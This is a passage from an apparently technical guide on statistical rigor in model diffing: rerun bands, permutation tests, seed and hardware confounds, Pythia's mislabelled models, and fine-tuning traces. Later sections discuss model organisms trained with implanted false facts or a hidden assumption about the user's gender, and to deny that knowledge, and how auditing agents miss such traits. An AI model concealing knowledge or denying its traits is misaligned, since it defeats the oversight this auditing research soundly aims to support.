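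Some features are much less stable than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This is much higher than 30%, probably because the model and dictionary were smaller and the matching rule considered only decoder vectors. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, and removing them had a much larger effect than removing four times as many unstable ones.

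Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so they were not pure noise, but each run divided that region into features differently. A detector that compares whole regions, or only features that recur across seeds, should therefore be less sensitive to the dictionary seed than one that compares every feature individually.

Two features that match well may still have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in vision encoders, networks that convert images into vectors. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from an autoencoder trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of the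 pairs passed. None passed in the controls, which used random decoder directions or shuffled matches. These results come from image models, but they suggest that a steering result for one feature needs repeating with another dictionary seed.

The choice of test prompts can also change which feature a detector reports. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that separate GPT-2's failures from its successes at naming the person who receives an object. On their original 300 prompts, the top-ranked feature was number 17,491, whose automatic label concerned cryptographic keys. It was active when the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 93.3% of those prompts.

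They then generated four more sets of prompts with new seeds, keeping GPT-2 and the autoencoder fixed. Feature 17,491, which ranked first in the original set, did not rank first in any of the new ones. GPT-2's failure on the "keys" prompts was much more robust, with a rate of at least 75% in all five sets. The ranking was fragile because the leading features were nearly tied. The top ten in the original set had effect sizes between 2.66 and 2.93, so a slightly different sample could easily put another feature first.

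### Choosing the level at which to re-seed

A seed-only pair should share all training up to the point where the two variants' training separated, then repeat the rest with different seeds.

| How the two variants separated | Matching seed-only pair |
|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch on different data | Two full pretraining runs of one recipe, each with its own post-training |
| Different continuations of a partly trained model | Two continuations of that model on the same data, with different seeds |
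| Different fine-tunings of one base model | Two fine-tunings of that base model with the same recipe and different seeds |

A model and its fine-tuned version also separate at the start of fine-tuning, so their seed-only pair is again two fine-tunings of the original model. Models F and U separated at the start of pretraining, so their seed-only pair requires full pretraining reruns.

Re-seeding too late makes ordinary variation look like an effect of the recipe. In Chang and colleagues' results, the correlation between two models with different pretraining data is 0.221 short of perfect. The models separated at the start of pretraining, so the right reference is the distance between runs re-seeded at that point, 0.189, and the models' distance is only 1.17 times as large. Measured against the distance between two post-training seeds, 0.016, it would be almost 14 times as large. Re-seeding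 too early causes the opposite error. If the variants are two fine-tunings of one base model, the distance between separate pretraining runs may be large enough to hide a real effect.

The rule depends on where the training separated, not on which stage is usually noisiest, since that varies. In BERT studies cited by Chang and colleagues, a new fine-tuning seed changed the model's answers more than a new pretraining seed did. A late separation can also matter. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which models that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical post-training.

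Pretraining is expensive, so it is tempting to run it once and repeat only the cheaper stages. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show why this doesn't work. They study methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, but the argument applies to any two-stage process. With *I* runs of the early stage and *J* runs of the late stage from each, the variance of the average score is

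(*σ*²<sub>early</sub> + *σ*²<sub>late</sub> / *J*) / *I*

Increasing *J* shrinks only the late-stage term. With one early run, the variance can never fall below *σ*²<sub>early</sub>.

In Chang and colleagues' figures, pretraining runs account for 32% of the variance in the non-refusal rate and post-training seeds for 19%. With one base model, unlimited post-training seeds would reduce the standard error from 3.44 points to only about 2.7. Three base models with one post-training seed each reduce it to 1.99.

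On a fixed budget, some repetition of the cheap stage is still worthwhile. Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of late runs for each early one, rounded up to a whole number:

*J* = √[(*σ*²<sub>late</sub> / *σ*²<sub>early</sub>) × (cost of an early run / cost of a late run)]

Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours for a pretraining run and about 32 to post-train and test one model. Combined with the variances above, these figures give 3.7 post-training seeds for each pretraining run, which rounds to four. If a public collection such as DataDecide already contains the pretraining runs, a laboratory should use every available run before adding more post-training seeds to any one of them.

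## Testing a difference against seed-only pairs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats reruns as the control condition for any comparison of recipes, and Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test for model diffing. They compare a model's distance from its fine-tuned versions with the distances among those versions. Their study produced a clear detection, a borderline result and a null result, and they later had to withdraw one of their findings.

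### The graph and the distance

They started from Qwen3-1.7B and used three methods to train it to call software functions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on worked examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the better answer in each pair. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

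The method compares models by building a co-activation graph for each one. Two sparse autoencoders, both trained only on the original model, convert the activations at layers 14 and 22 into features. Each model processes the same 500 passages of ordinary text, and the method uses the last token of each passage, where 50 features are active at each layer. This gives up to 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a layer-14 feature with a layer-22 feature per passage. A pair's strength is the product of its two activations. The method keeps the 2,000 strongest pairs from each passage, averages their strengths over all the passages, and uses the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages as the edges of the graph.

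All the models share the same features, so their edges can be matched directly. If *A* and *B* are the edge sets of two models, the distance between them is

*D* = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The edge-Jaccard similarity is the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in at least one, and the distance *D* is one minus this similarity. If training replaces *x* of the 10,000 edges, *D* equals 2*x* / (10,000 + *x*), so replacing 300 edges gives a distance of 0.058. An edge means only that two features tend to be active together, and a separate causal test did not establish that the model's mechanism had changed.

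### The rerun band

The rerun band is the range of distances between runs of one recipe. With *k* runs there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 seed-only pairs, so four runs give six distances. Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the original model to each fine-tuned one, which they call a contrast, and count how many contrasts exceed every distance in the band.

| Training | Runs in the band | Distance between runs | Distance from the original model | Contrasts outside the band |
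|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The fifth SFT contrast comes from an earlier model with a different seeding method, which they left out of the band.)

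SFT replaced about 294 to 317 of the 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs differed in about 175 to 194. The change is therefore well outside the band, and it was also outside the band on a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B. DPO lies at the edge of its band at all three training lengths. The detection rule, fixed in advance, required all four contrasts to be outside the band, so DPO does not count as a detection. GRPO lies inside its band, which means only that the test did not detect a change.

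The choice of distance matters much more for the borderline case, DPO at 29 steps. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other measures, two of which use no dictionary. With the SFT band enlarged to 20 runs, all 20 contrasts fell outside it on every measure. For DPO at 29 steps, the number outside varied with the measure, from none to three of four.

A band also has to reflect every source of variation that a real rerun would have. The DPO runs had different starting values for their added weights, but all saw the training examples in the same order. When Chen and colleagues trained four more 29-step runs and shuffled the examples each time, the standard deviation of the rerun distances rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and the one contrast that had been outside the band no longer was.

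A band measured for one recipe also can't be used to judge another. The SFT runs in the table changed only a small set of added weights. When Chen and colleagues let SFT change all the weights, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps, the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart and the contrasts rose to between 0.308 and 0.319. The contrasts for both versions of SFT clearly exceed their own bands. But judged against the band from the full-weight reruns, the original SFT contrasts of about 0.06 would look smaller than rerun noise.

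A band built from a single pair of runs is especially unreliable. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, give an example from repeated evaluations of one untrained model, Qwen3-8B. They counted a mathematics problem as newly solved if the model failed all 128 attempts in one evaluation and succeeded at least once in another. In one pair of evaluations, the unchanged model "newly solved" 7 of 25 problems, each with exactly one success. Requiring two successes would have removed all seven and apparently cut the false-positive rate to zero, but that threshold was suggested by the same pair it was checked on. Across all 110 ordered pairs of eleven evaluations, the two-success rule still had a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

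### A signature that was already in the original model

Before comparing distances, Chen and colleagues tested a simpler kind of claim, that a trained model has some measured property because of its training. In the GRPO model's graph, a few layer-22 features receive much of the total edge weight, with 42.9% going to the top 1% of active features.

This looks impressive in a significance test. In the original model's graph, the top 1% has a 42.7% share. Randomly reassigning the weights among the graph's edges, while keeping the connections in place, lowered that share to 33.0% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The real share was about 20 standard deviations higher. A study of the GRPO model alone would have found much the same result and could easily have reported it as a signature of reinforcement learning.

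The original model, though, has had no reinforcement learning, and its share is almost the same as the GRPO model's. The shuffle shows that the concentration is not due to chance, but it cannot show where the concentration came from. For any property *P* measured on a single model, the amount to attribute to training is the change

Δ*P* = *P*(trained model) − *P*(original model)

which here is about 0.2 percentage points. This comparison costs almost nothing when the original model is available. It doesn't replace the rerun band, since a change of 0.2 points could itself be run-to-run variation.

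### A trend that came from the hardware

In the first version of the study, the number of DPO contrasts outside the band rose with training, from none of four at 12 steps to two at 29 steps and all four at 60. Chen and colleagues interpreted this as an effect that grew with the amount of training.

They later found that they could not reproduce the original model's graph on newer graphics processors. With the same model, text, autoencoders and code, the new graph was 0.0367 from the old one, about the distance between two training runs. They had built the original model's graph on Nvidia L40S processors and the DPO graphs on A100s and H100s, so every contrast combined the effects of training and hardware.

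To check this explanation, they rebuilt four of the old graphs on the processor types that had first produced them, and each matched the original bit for bit. The same graphs rebuilt on an H200 were 0.03 to 0.037 away from the originals. The likely cause is that processors round slightly differently, which can reorder edges near the 10,000-edge cutoff. Many edges are probably that close, since a quarter of the retained edges have weights between 14.3 and 17.2 in a graph whose largest weight is 3,597.

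With every graph built on an H200, the counts became three, one and three out of four, and Chen and colleagues withdrew the trend. The average DPO distance is nearly flat, at 0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342. SFT's contrasts had been 0.0588 to 0.0630 before the correction. Its result held because its margin was large compared with the shift in those contrasts.

The hardware effect belongs to *N*, the measurement part of the score, but unlike sampling noise, it doesn't average out over repeated measurements on the same machines. An identical-model test would have revealed it if the two copies had run on different processors. The test has to use the same setup as the real comparison, including the hardware.

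### What *k* runs can certify

SFT's contrasts exceed the band by a wide margin. The usual measure of how improbable this would be by chance is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than rerunning the fine-tuning does. Chen and colleagues formalize this by treating the original model as one more run. With the four fine-tuned runs, that makes five models, which are exchangeable under the null, meaning that any of them is equally likely to occupy any position.

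Suppose one of the five models is always an outlier, far from the other four. (Bad runs do occur. Van der Wal and colleagues found two with loss spikes among ten.) The outlier has a one-in-five chance of being the original model. If it is, all four contrasts exceed all six rerun distances by chance alone. The probability would still be one in five if the outlier were ten times farther away.

One in five is also the highest this probability can be under the null. If all *k* contrasts exceed every rerun distance, the original model is the odd one out, and only one model can be. If models A and B both were, then for any third model C, the distance A–C would have to exceed B–C, because the pair B–C does not include A. By the same argument, B–C would have to exceed A–C, which is a contradiction. Under the null, all *k* + 1 models are equally likely to be the odd one out, so each has a probability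 of at most 1/(*k* + 1).

With four runs, the best possible result is therefore *p* ≤ 1/5. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes 19 runs, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs and found every contrast (0.0571 to 0.0635) outside a band of 0.0298 to 0.0390, which gives *p* ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048. The band had also widened considerably, since a range can only grow as runs are added. A researcher with *k* reruns but only one contrast to test has a slightly weaker limit of 1/*k*.

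Twenty runs give 190 rerun distances but only 20 independent draws, so the distances don't justify a p-value near 1/191. Each run appears in 19 of the pairs, and one unusual run shifts all 19 distances together. Chen and colleagues prove that some exchangeable distributions reach the limits exactly, so no other method using the same ranks could improve on those limits without further assumptions.

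The same dependence explains why they treat their *z* score as descriptive. The earlier SFT model lies 0.0598 from the original, while the six distances between the four seeded runs average 0.0356, with a standard deviation of 0.00136:

*z* = (0.0598 − 0.0356) / 0.00136 ≈ 17.8

A *z* of 17.8 shows that the gap is large compared with the spread of the reruns. It would correspond to a probability below 10<sup>−70</sup> if the rerun distances were independent draws from a known normal distribution. But the six distances are between pairs of the same four models, so they are not independent, and nobody has checked the shape of their distribution anywhere near that far out.

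A large *z* can also come from too small a denominator. An earlier draft by Chen and colleagues reported a *z* of magnitude 30.7 for a different similarity measure, which the software had stored to four decimal places. The 15 rerun values were all 0.9989, 0.9990 or 0.9991, and their standard deviation was less than half a rounding step. Chen and colleagues withdrew that figure and now compute *z* only when the standard deviation is larger than the rounding step.

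Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the original model is the common starting point of the fine-tuning runs, rather than another run. If each run replaced its own random set of edges, two runs would differ in both sets and would be about twice as far from each other as from the original. Contrasts with the original would then fall below the band, which suggests that a false detection is less likely than the limit allows. However, they do not claim that this holds for edge-Jaccard distance on their models.

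Models F and U from the running example avoid this difficulty because the laboratory pretrained both from scratch. If the virology filter made no difference, model F would be one more run of model U's recipe. The obstacle is the compute needed for reruns. At the 745 GPU-hours that Chang and colleagues used to pretrain a one-billion-parameter model, 19 reruns of model U would take about 14,000.

### Comparing two variants with several runs each

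Dividing the runs between the two variants is much more efficient. Suppose the laboratory trains three runs of F's recipe and three of U's, all with different seeds, and measures the distance between every two models. These are invented results, in arbitrary units:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F1** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| **F2** | 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
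| **F3** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| **U1** | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **U2** | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **U3** | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

A suitable test statistic is the gap

*G* = (average distance between variants) − (average distance within variants)

The nine distances between an F run and a U run average 7. The six distances between two runs of the same variant average 5, so *G* = 2. A laboratory that had trained only F3 and U3 would have measured a distance of 5 and found nothing unusual.

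If the filter has no effect, the labels F and U are arbitrary, and any other division of the six models into two groups of three could equally have been the real one. The test therefore calculates *G* for every division. For example, exchanging F2 with U3 gives the groups {F1, F3, U3} and {F2, U1, U2}. The within-group average rises to 6, the between-group average falls to 6.33, and *G* drops to 0.33. None of the other eight false divisions gives a larger *G*.

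The p-value is the share of divisions with a *G* at least as large as the real one. There are 20 ways to label three of six models F, but swapping all the F and U labels leaves *G* unchanged, so only 10 divisions are distinct. Only the real one reaches 2, so *p* = 1/10. This is the lowest possible p-value with six models divided this way, however far apart the two variants are. The general reason, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is that the observed arrangement is always one of the permutations counted, so the p-value can never be zero.

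| Runs of F and U | Distinct divisions | Lowest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 1 and 19 | 20 | 0.050 |

The last row is the rerun band, which has a single model on one side. It needs 20 models to reach a p-value of 0.05, whereas seven models split into groups of three and four can reach 0.029. Adding an eighth model to make two groups of four doesn't lower this limit, because each division then appears under two labelings. It does make the estimate of *G* more precise, so a real difference is more likely to reach the limit.

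If the score is signed and the researcher predicted the direction of the difference in advance, all 20 labelings of six models count separately, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. This doesn't work for distances, because they have no sign.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds each and compared them on four metrics. On every metric, all three runs of one version scored higher than all three of the other. The exact two-sided rank test gave a p-value of 0.10 each time, which counts as nonsignificant but is the lowest value the test can give with three runs per version. Welch's t-test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 on the same data, but it assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, and three runs per version are too few to check this.

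Chen and colleagues compared SFT and DPO this way at 29 steps, scoring each run by its distance from the original model. The four SFT runs scored 0.0571 to 0.0615 and the four DPO runs 0.0317 to 0.0356. Under the null, the two groups would separate completely, in either order, with probability at most 2/70 = 1/35. This is stronger evidence than the 1/5 from SFT's four-run band, although they calculated it only after seeing the results.

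The test also doesn't identify the cause of a difference. SFT used ten times DPO's learning rate and different training examples, so the test shows that the two recipes have different effects but not which part of the recipe is responsible. Similarly, a small p-value for F and U would be evidence against run-to-run variation as the explanation, but not against the missing academic prose.

### When matching seeds helps

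Researchers sometimes train both variants with the same seeds, so that each F run has a matching U run. For a signed score, they can subtract within each pair and test the differences. If the variants are equivalent, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The sign-flip test goes through all 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns of signs for *n* pairs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average. If the score is a distance, the equivalent test swaps the labels F and U within each pair and recomputes *G*.

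The lowest possible two-sided *p* is 2/2<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* matched pairs, which is 1/8 for four pairs and 1/32 for six. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used this test to compare small game-playing agents trained with matched seeds. One design was ahead on all ten seeds, giving *p* = 0.002, and another was ahead on all twenty, giving *p* = 0.000002. Both are the lowest values possible for that number of seeds. Matching is a disadvantage when runs are scarce, because the test may exchange labels only within a pair, which raises the lowest possible *p*. With eight runs, that minimum is 1/35 if the runs are unmatched and 1/8 if they form four matched pairs.

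In return, matching can remove a large part of *R*. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over *n* pairs as

Var(matched) = Var(unmatched) − (2/*n*) × Cov(*F*, *U*)

The covariance is positive if a seed that gives a high score for one variant tends to give a high score for the other. If both variants have the same variance and their scores have correlation *ρ*, then *r* matched runs estimate the difference as precisely as *r* / (1 − *ρ*) unmatched ones. With a correlation of 0.9, each matched run is equivalent to ten unmatched ones. Matching has no benefit if the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

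Sharma found correlations mostly above 0.9 in an economic simulation where AI agents learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income. With 22 seeds per policy, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039 on the Gini scale. The matched analysis gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027, and an unmatched analysis of the same runs gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few broad policies the agents settled on, with or without the basic income.

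Pretraining probably doesn't work like this. Reusing a seed made Chang and colleagues' runs only slightly more alike. Matching F and U by seed would therefore gain little, and it would raise the lowest possible p-value.

Sharing a trained starting model is much more effective than sharing a seed number. Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 BERT models further on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in them. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models, a spread that could easily hide a moderate effect. Because each altered model had its own original to compare with, the average drop of 0.162 was clear (*p* = 0.001).

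The researcher should choose between the matched and unmatched tests before seeing the results, because trying both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false-positive rate.

### Why runs are the unit of replication

A laboratory with one F model and one U model can still get a tiny p-value by testing both on thousands of prompts. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) used such a test to compare two image classifiers, randomly exchanging their predictions on each image and recalculating the difference in accuracy. They noted that this tests whether one trained network is better than another, not whether one architecture is better, because it includes no variation from retraining. Testing F and U on more prompts has the same limit, since it reduces only *N*.

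A single run can be very unrepresentative. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a version of the language model OLMo-2 16 times on the same stored answers to arithmetic problems, with random rewards. Its accuracy before training was 13.5%. The best run reached 80.0%, an increase that would be statistically significant on any test with enough questions. The average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average.

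Prompts still matter, because a different set would give somewhat different scores. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both sources of uncertainty. It repeatedly resamples the runs with replacement, separately resamples the test items, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results estimates the uncertainty. If each pretraining run has several fine-tuned versions, the method first averages over them so that they don't count as extra pretraining runs.

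They used it to compare the 25 further-trained models with 25 new ones that had seen the swapped text from the start of pretraining. The new models' bias score was 0.064 lower. Resampling only the runs gave *p* = 0.005, resampling only the 60 occupations gave *p* = 0.053, and resampling both gave *p* = 0.132. Ignoring either source of variation would therefore have made weak evidence look much stronger.

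The bootstrap suits a set of 25 runs better than a set of three because its justification assumes large samples. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times. A permutation test is safer for such a small set because its p-value is valid for any number of runs.

Reveron-Fonseca measured how much each source contributes. The study trained two types of agent on 30 matched seeds, tested every one on the same 64 maps, and repeated each test three times with the weights fixed. Maps play the same role for these agents as prompts do for a language model. For *n*<sub>s</sub> seeds, *n*<sub>m</sub> maps and *n*<sub>r</sub> repeats, the variance of the average score is

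*σ*²<sub>seed</sub> / *n*<sub>s</sub> + *σ*²<sub>seed×map</sub> / (*n*<sub>s</sub>*n*<sub>m</sub>) + *σ*²<sub>noise</sub> / (*n*<sub>s</sub>*n*<sub>m</sub>*n*<sub>r</sub>)

The middle term accounts for particular seeds doing better on particular maps. More seeds reduce all three terms, more maps reduce the last two, and more repeats reduce only the last. Detecting a five-point gap in success rate with 80% power would take 43 matched seeds with one test per run. Three tests per run would reduce that only to 36, because most of the variation came from the seeds.

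By contrast, for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, noise in the tests accounted for 76% of the variance between seeds, and repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of 30 agents. Detecting a ten-point gap in the share of successful agents would take 93 seeds with one test and 46 with three. A detector that reports only "different" or "not different" could have the same weakness, and repeating the evaluation of existing models a few times would show whether it does.

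A claim about maps outside the test set needs a further variance term, *σ*²<sub>map</sub> / *n*<sub>m</sub>, which adding seeds does not reduce. Estimating the gap between the two types of agent to within five points took 21 seeds for the fixed maps but 178 for new ones. These figures come from tiny networks in a simple grid world and won't apply to language models, but a laboratory can estimate the same variances from a small pilot with its own detector.

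Saved checkpoints from one training run are not replicates either, because they share its starting weights and data order. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each seed's training run as one replicate and treats its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. It does this either by giving each run its own baseline in the statistical model or by calculating standard errors that allow for correlation within a run. If the laboratory tests its detector on ten checkpoints of model F and ten of model U, it still has only one run of each recipe.

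## Unintended differences inside a documented pair

Pairs documented as differing in one respect often differ in several, because changing one part of a training run tends to force a change in another.

### Pythia's two copies of each model

The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia language models for controlled experiments. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Both models have the same architecture, batch size and number of steps, so they appear to be a variant pair that differs only in duplication.

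The standard Pile has about 334 billion tokens and the deduplicated copy about 207 billion. Every model trains for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or 299.9 billion tokens in total. The number of passes through the corpus is

epochs = tokens read in training / tokens in the corpus

This gives 0.90 passes over the standard Pile and 1.45 over the deduplicated one. Training of the standard model stops before the last tenth of its corpus, while the deduplicated model is trained on almost half of its corpus twice. Deduplication removed the copies that some documents had, but it also led to a second pass, which repeats whole documents whether or not they ever had a duplicate. A detector that separates the two models could be responding to either change.

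The mix of sources has probably changed too, because the Pile deliberately includes some sources more than once and deduplication presumably removes many of the extra copies.

When the corpus shrinks, the three quantities in the formula cannot all stay fixed, so more careful planning would not have solved the problem. A laboratory can keep the number of tokens the same and train for more epochs, as EleutherAI did, or keep the number of epochs the same and train for fewer steps. It can also add other text to restore the corpus to its original size, as in the running example, but this changes the corpus's contents.

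Saved checkpoints can rule out the extra epoch as the cause of a difference between the models in a pair. *MoPe* (2023), a study of privacy attacks, used the deduplicated models after one full pass through their data, which ends near step 98,700. EleutherAI saved a checkpoint every thousand steps, and at step 98,000 both models have trained on about 206 billion tokens without starting a second pass. Run-to-run variation is harder to control for, because the additional seeds that van der Wal and colleagues released were all trained on the standard Pile.

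Editing documents in place disturbs much less than removing them. Biderman and colleagues went back to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training in four of the deduplicated models and resumed training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The altered models made fewer stereotyped choices when matching pronouns to occupations. They point out that comparing two different datasets would have changed many other factors that they could not control. However, few target properties can be changed by swapping individual words.

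### Pairs without the documented difference

One Pythia pair may not differ in duplication at all. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model comes from a particular training run. Language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text, so the probabilities they assign to training examples correlate with training order. A model from an independent run should show no such correlation, because developers shuffle the data. The test indicated that the 2.8-billion-parameter "deduplicated" model had trained on the standard Pile, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−60</sup>.

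*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post, describes a check that uses a different method. Its author restarted training from the model's first checkpoint, once on each corpus, and measured how far the resulting weights were from the published ones. Training on the standard Pile came closer in every set of experiments, though by a small margin (a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the best reproduction). For the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, used as a control, training on the deduplicated Pile came closer, as it should. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Since two such different methods gave the same result, the case for a mislabelled model looks strong.

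The same investigation found a corrupt set of weight files in the latest release of the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model. At every step, these files held copies of the deduplicated model's weights. Anyone who used them to compare the two models was unknowingly comparing the deduplicated model with itself, so a detector that correctly found no difference would have looked like a failure. EleutherAI is replacing the files.

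### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuned pairs avoid the problem of corpus size because both models share all their pretraining. Their confounds come mostly from narrow fine-tuning data. The averaged activation differences that revealed words like "culinary" in a model trained on cake facts also reveal the subject of fine-tuning in many other model organisms. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave an agent the words decoded from the differences and text that the fine-tuned model produced when they added the differences to its activations. In up to five exchanges with the models, the agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

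Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces show up even on unrelated text because of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the constant shift from the fine-tuned model's activations while leaving the rest alone:

*h*′ = *h*<sub>tuned</sub> + [(*h*<sub>original</sub> − *h*<sub>tuned</sub>) · *u*] *u*

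Here *h* is an activation and *u* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the average difference. The formula resets the activation to the original model's value along that direction. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would imply. The result for Gemma was unclear because resetting almost any direction harmed that model.

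Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. Adding 4,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents was enough to reduce them substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent did better on average than roughly identifying the topic. Llama's belief in the implanted false facts also weakened, but the other two models lost much less of that belief, so the traces can weaken without a comparable loss of the trained trait.

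A detector that reads these traces may therefore be detecting narrow training. Suppose it reports "cakes" for a model trained on false cake facts. It would probably report the same for a model trained on true cake facts, because every document in the training set is about cakes. The detector has found the subject of the data, which is useful, but not a false belief. It could also fail in the cases that matter most, because a trait such as sycophancy can arise in broad chat training, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after training of that kind.

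The model that wrote the training documents can leave its own mark. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, studied the false-fact organisms from the same collection. They started each text with an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", then chose every following token from exaggerated scores:

score = (1 + *β*) log *p*<sub>tuned</sub> − *β* log *p*<sub>original</sub>

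With *β* = 1, tokens that fine-tuning made more likely get an extra boost. The outputs contained many of the implanted facts, but they also repeatedly mentioned a fictitious Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in one set of models, the chair of a drug-approval committee in another and a chief technology officer in a third. The Claude model that generated the documents had reused her across all five unrelated subjects, and in four of them she appears in 25% to 56% of the documents. A detector that responded only to her name could distinguish these models from their originals without detecting any of the false facts. She appears in only 0.5% of the cake documents but turned up in 49% of the outputs, so an artefact that is rare in the data can still have a strong effect on the model.

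### The model that assumes its user is female

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built the model organism whose intended trait Google DeepMind's agent missed, and described it in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 500 samples of first-person questions for which the user's gender matters, with answers that assume the user is a woman. Further examples taught it to deny knowing the user's gender. Because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces, they also added ten times as many samples of unrelated chat from Alpaca, a public dataset. In an earlier draft without this addition, methods that read activations were unrealistically good at exposing another of their organisms, which hides a secret word.

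Google DeepMind's agent found that the altered model gave shorter answers and left code unformatted even when the prompt asked for formatting. In safety-critical conversations, the model also omitted the usual statement that it is an AI with limitations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports similar results from two other output-based methods, one that asks a language model to list differences and one that compares sparse-autoencoder features of the answers. On 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, both methods found shorter, less detailed answers that sometimes repeated themselves or broke off, but neither found the assumption about gender.

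Google DeepMind argues that the model organism failed here, not the agent. But the organism did learn its trait. Cywiński and colleagues asked it questions with two possible answers, where the right one depends on the user's gender, and it did about as well as the original Gemma did when told the gender in the prompt. It rarely shows the trait in ordinary conversation, however. Kempf and colleagues reviewed the answers to their 1,000 prompts and found that none stated the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the organism a chance to show the trait, and even on those it did so rarely and inconsistently. No method that reads only outputs could have found the trait in those answers, so the choice of prompts was at fault.

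That excuse is weaker for Google DeepMind's agent, which writes its own prompts and could have asked what to wear to a wedding. But its task was to find any systematic difference in at most ten turns. Missing formatting shows up in far more answers than an assumption about gender does, so the agent had a real difference to report long before it would have asked about weddings. It could therefore complete its task without finding the trait. The organism is a poor benchmark for that task because it has several real differences and the test accepts only one. However, real model updates also change many things at once, so an auditor who has to find one particular trait can't dismiss the result as an artefact.

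The short answers may come from the Alpaca data, which made up most of the training examples and generally contains brief replies. If so, using that data to remove one confound introduced another. Comparing the original model with one fine-tuned only on the Alpaca samples, a confound-only pair, could show whether the data shortened the answers.

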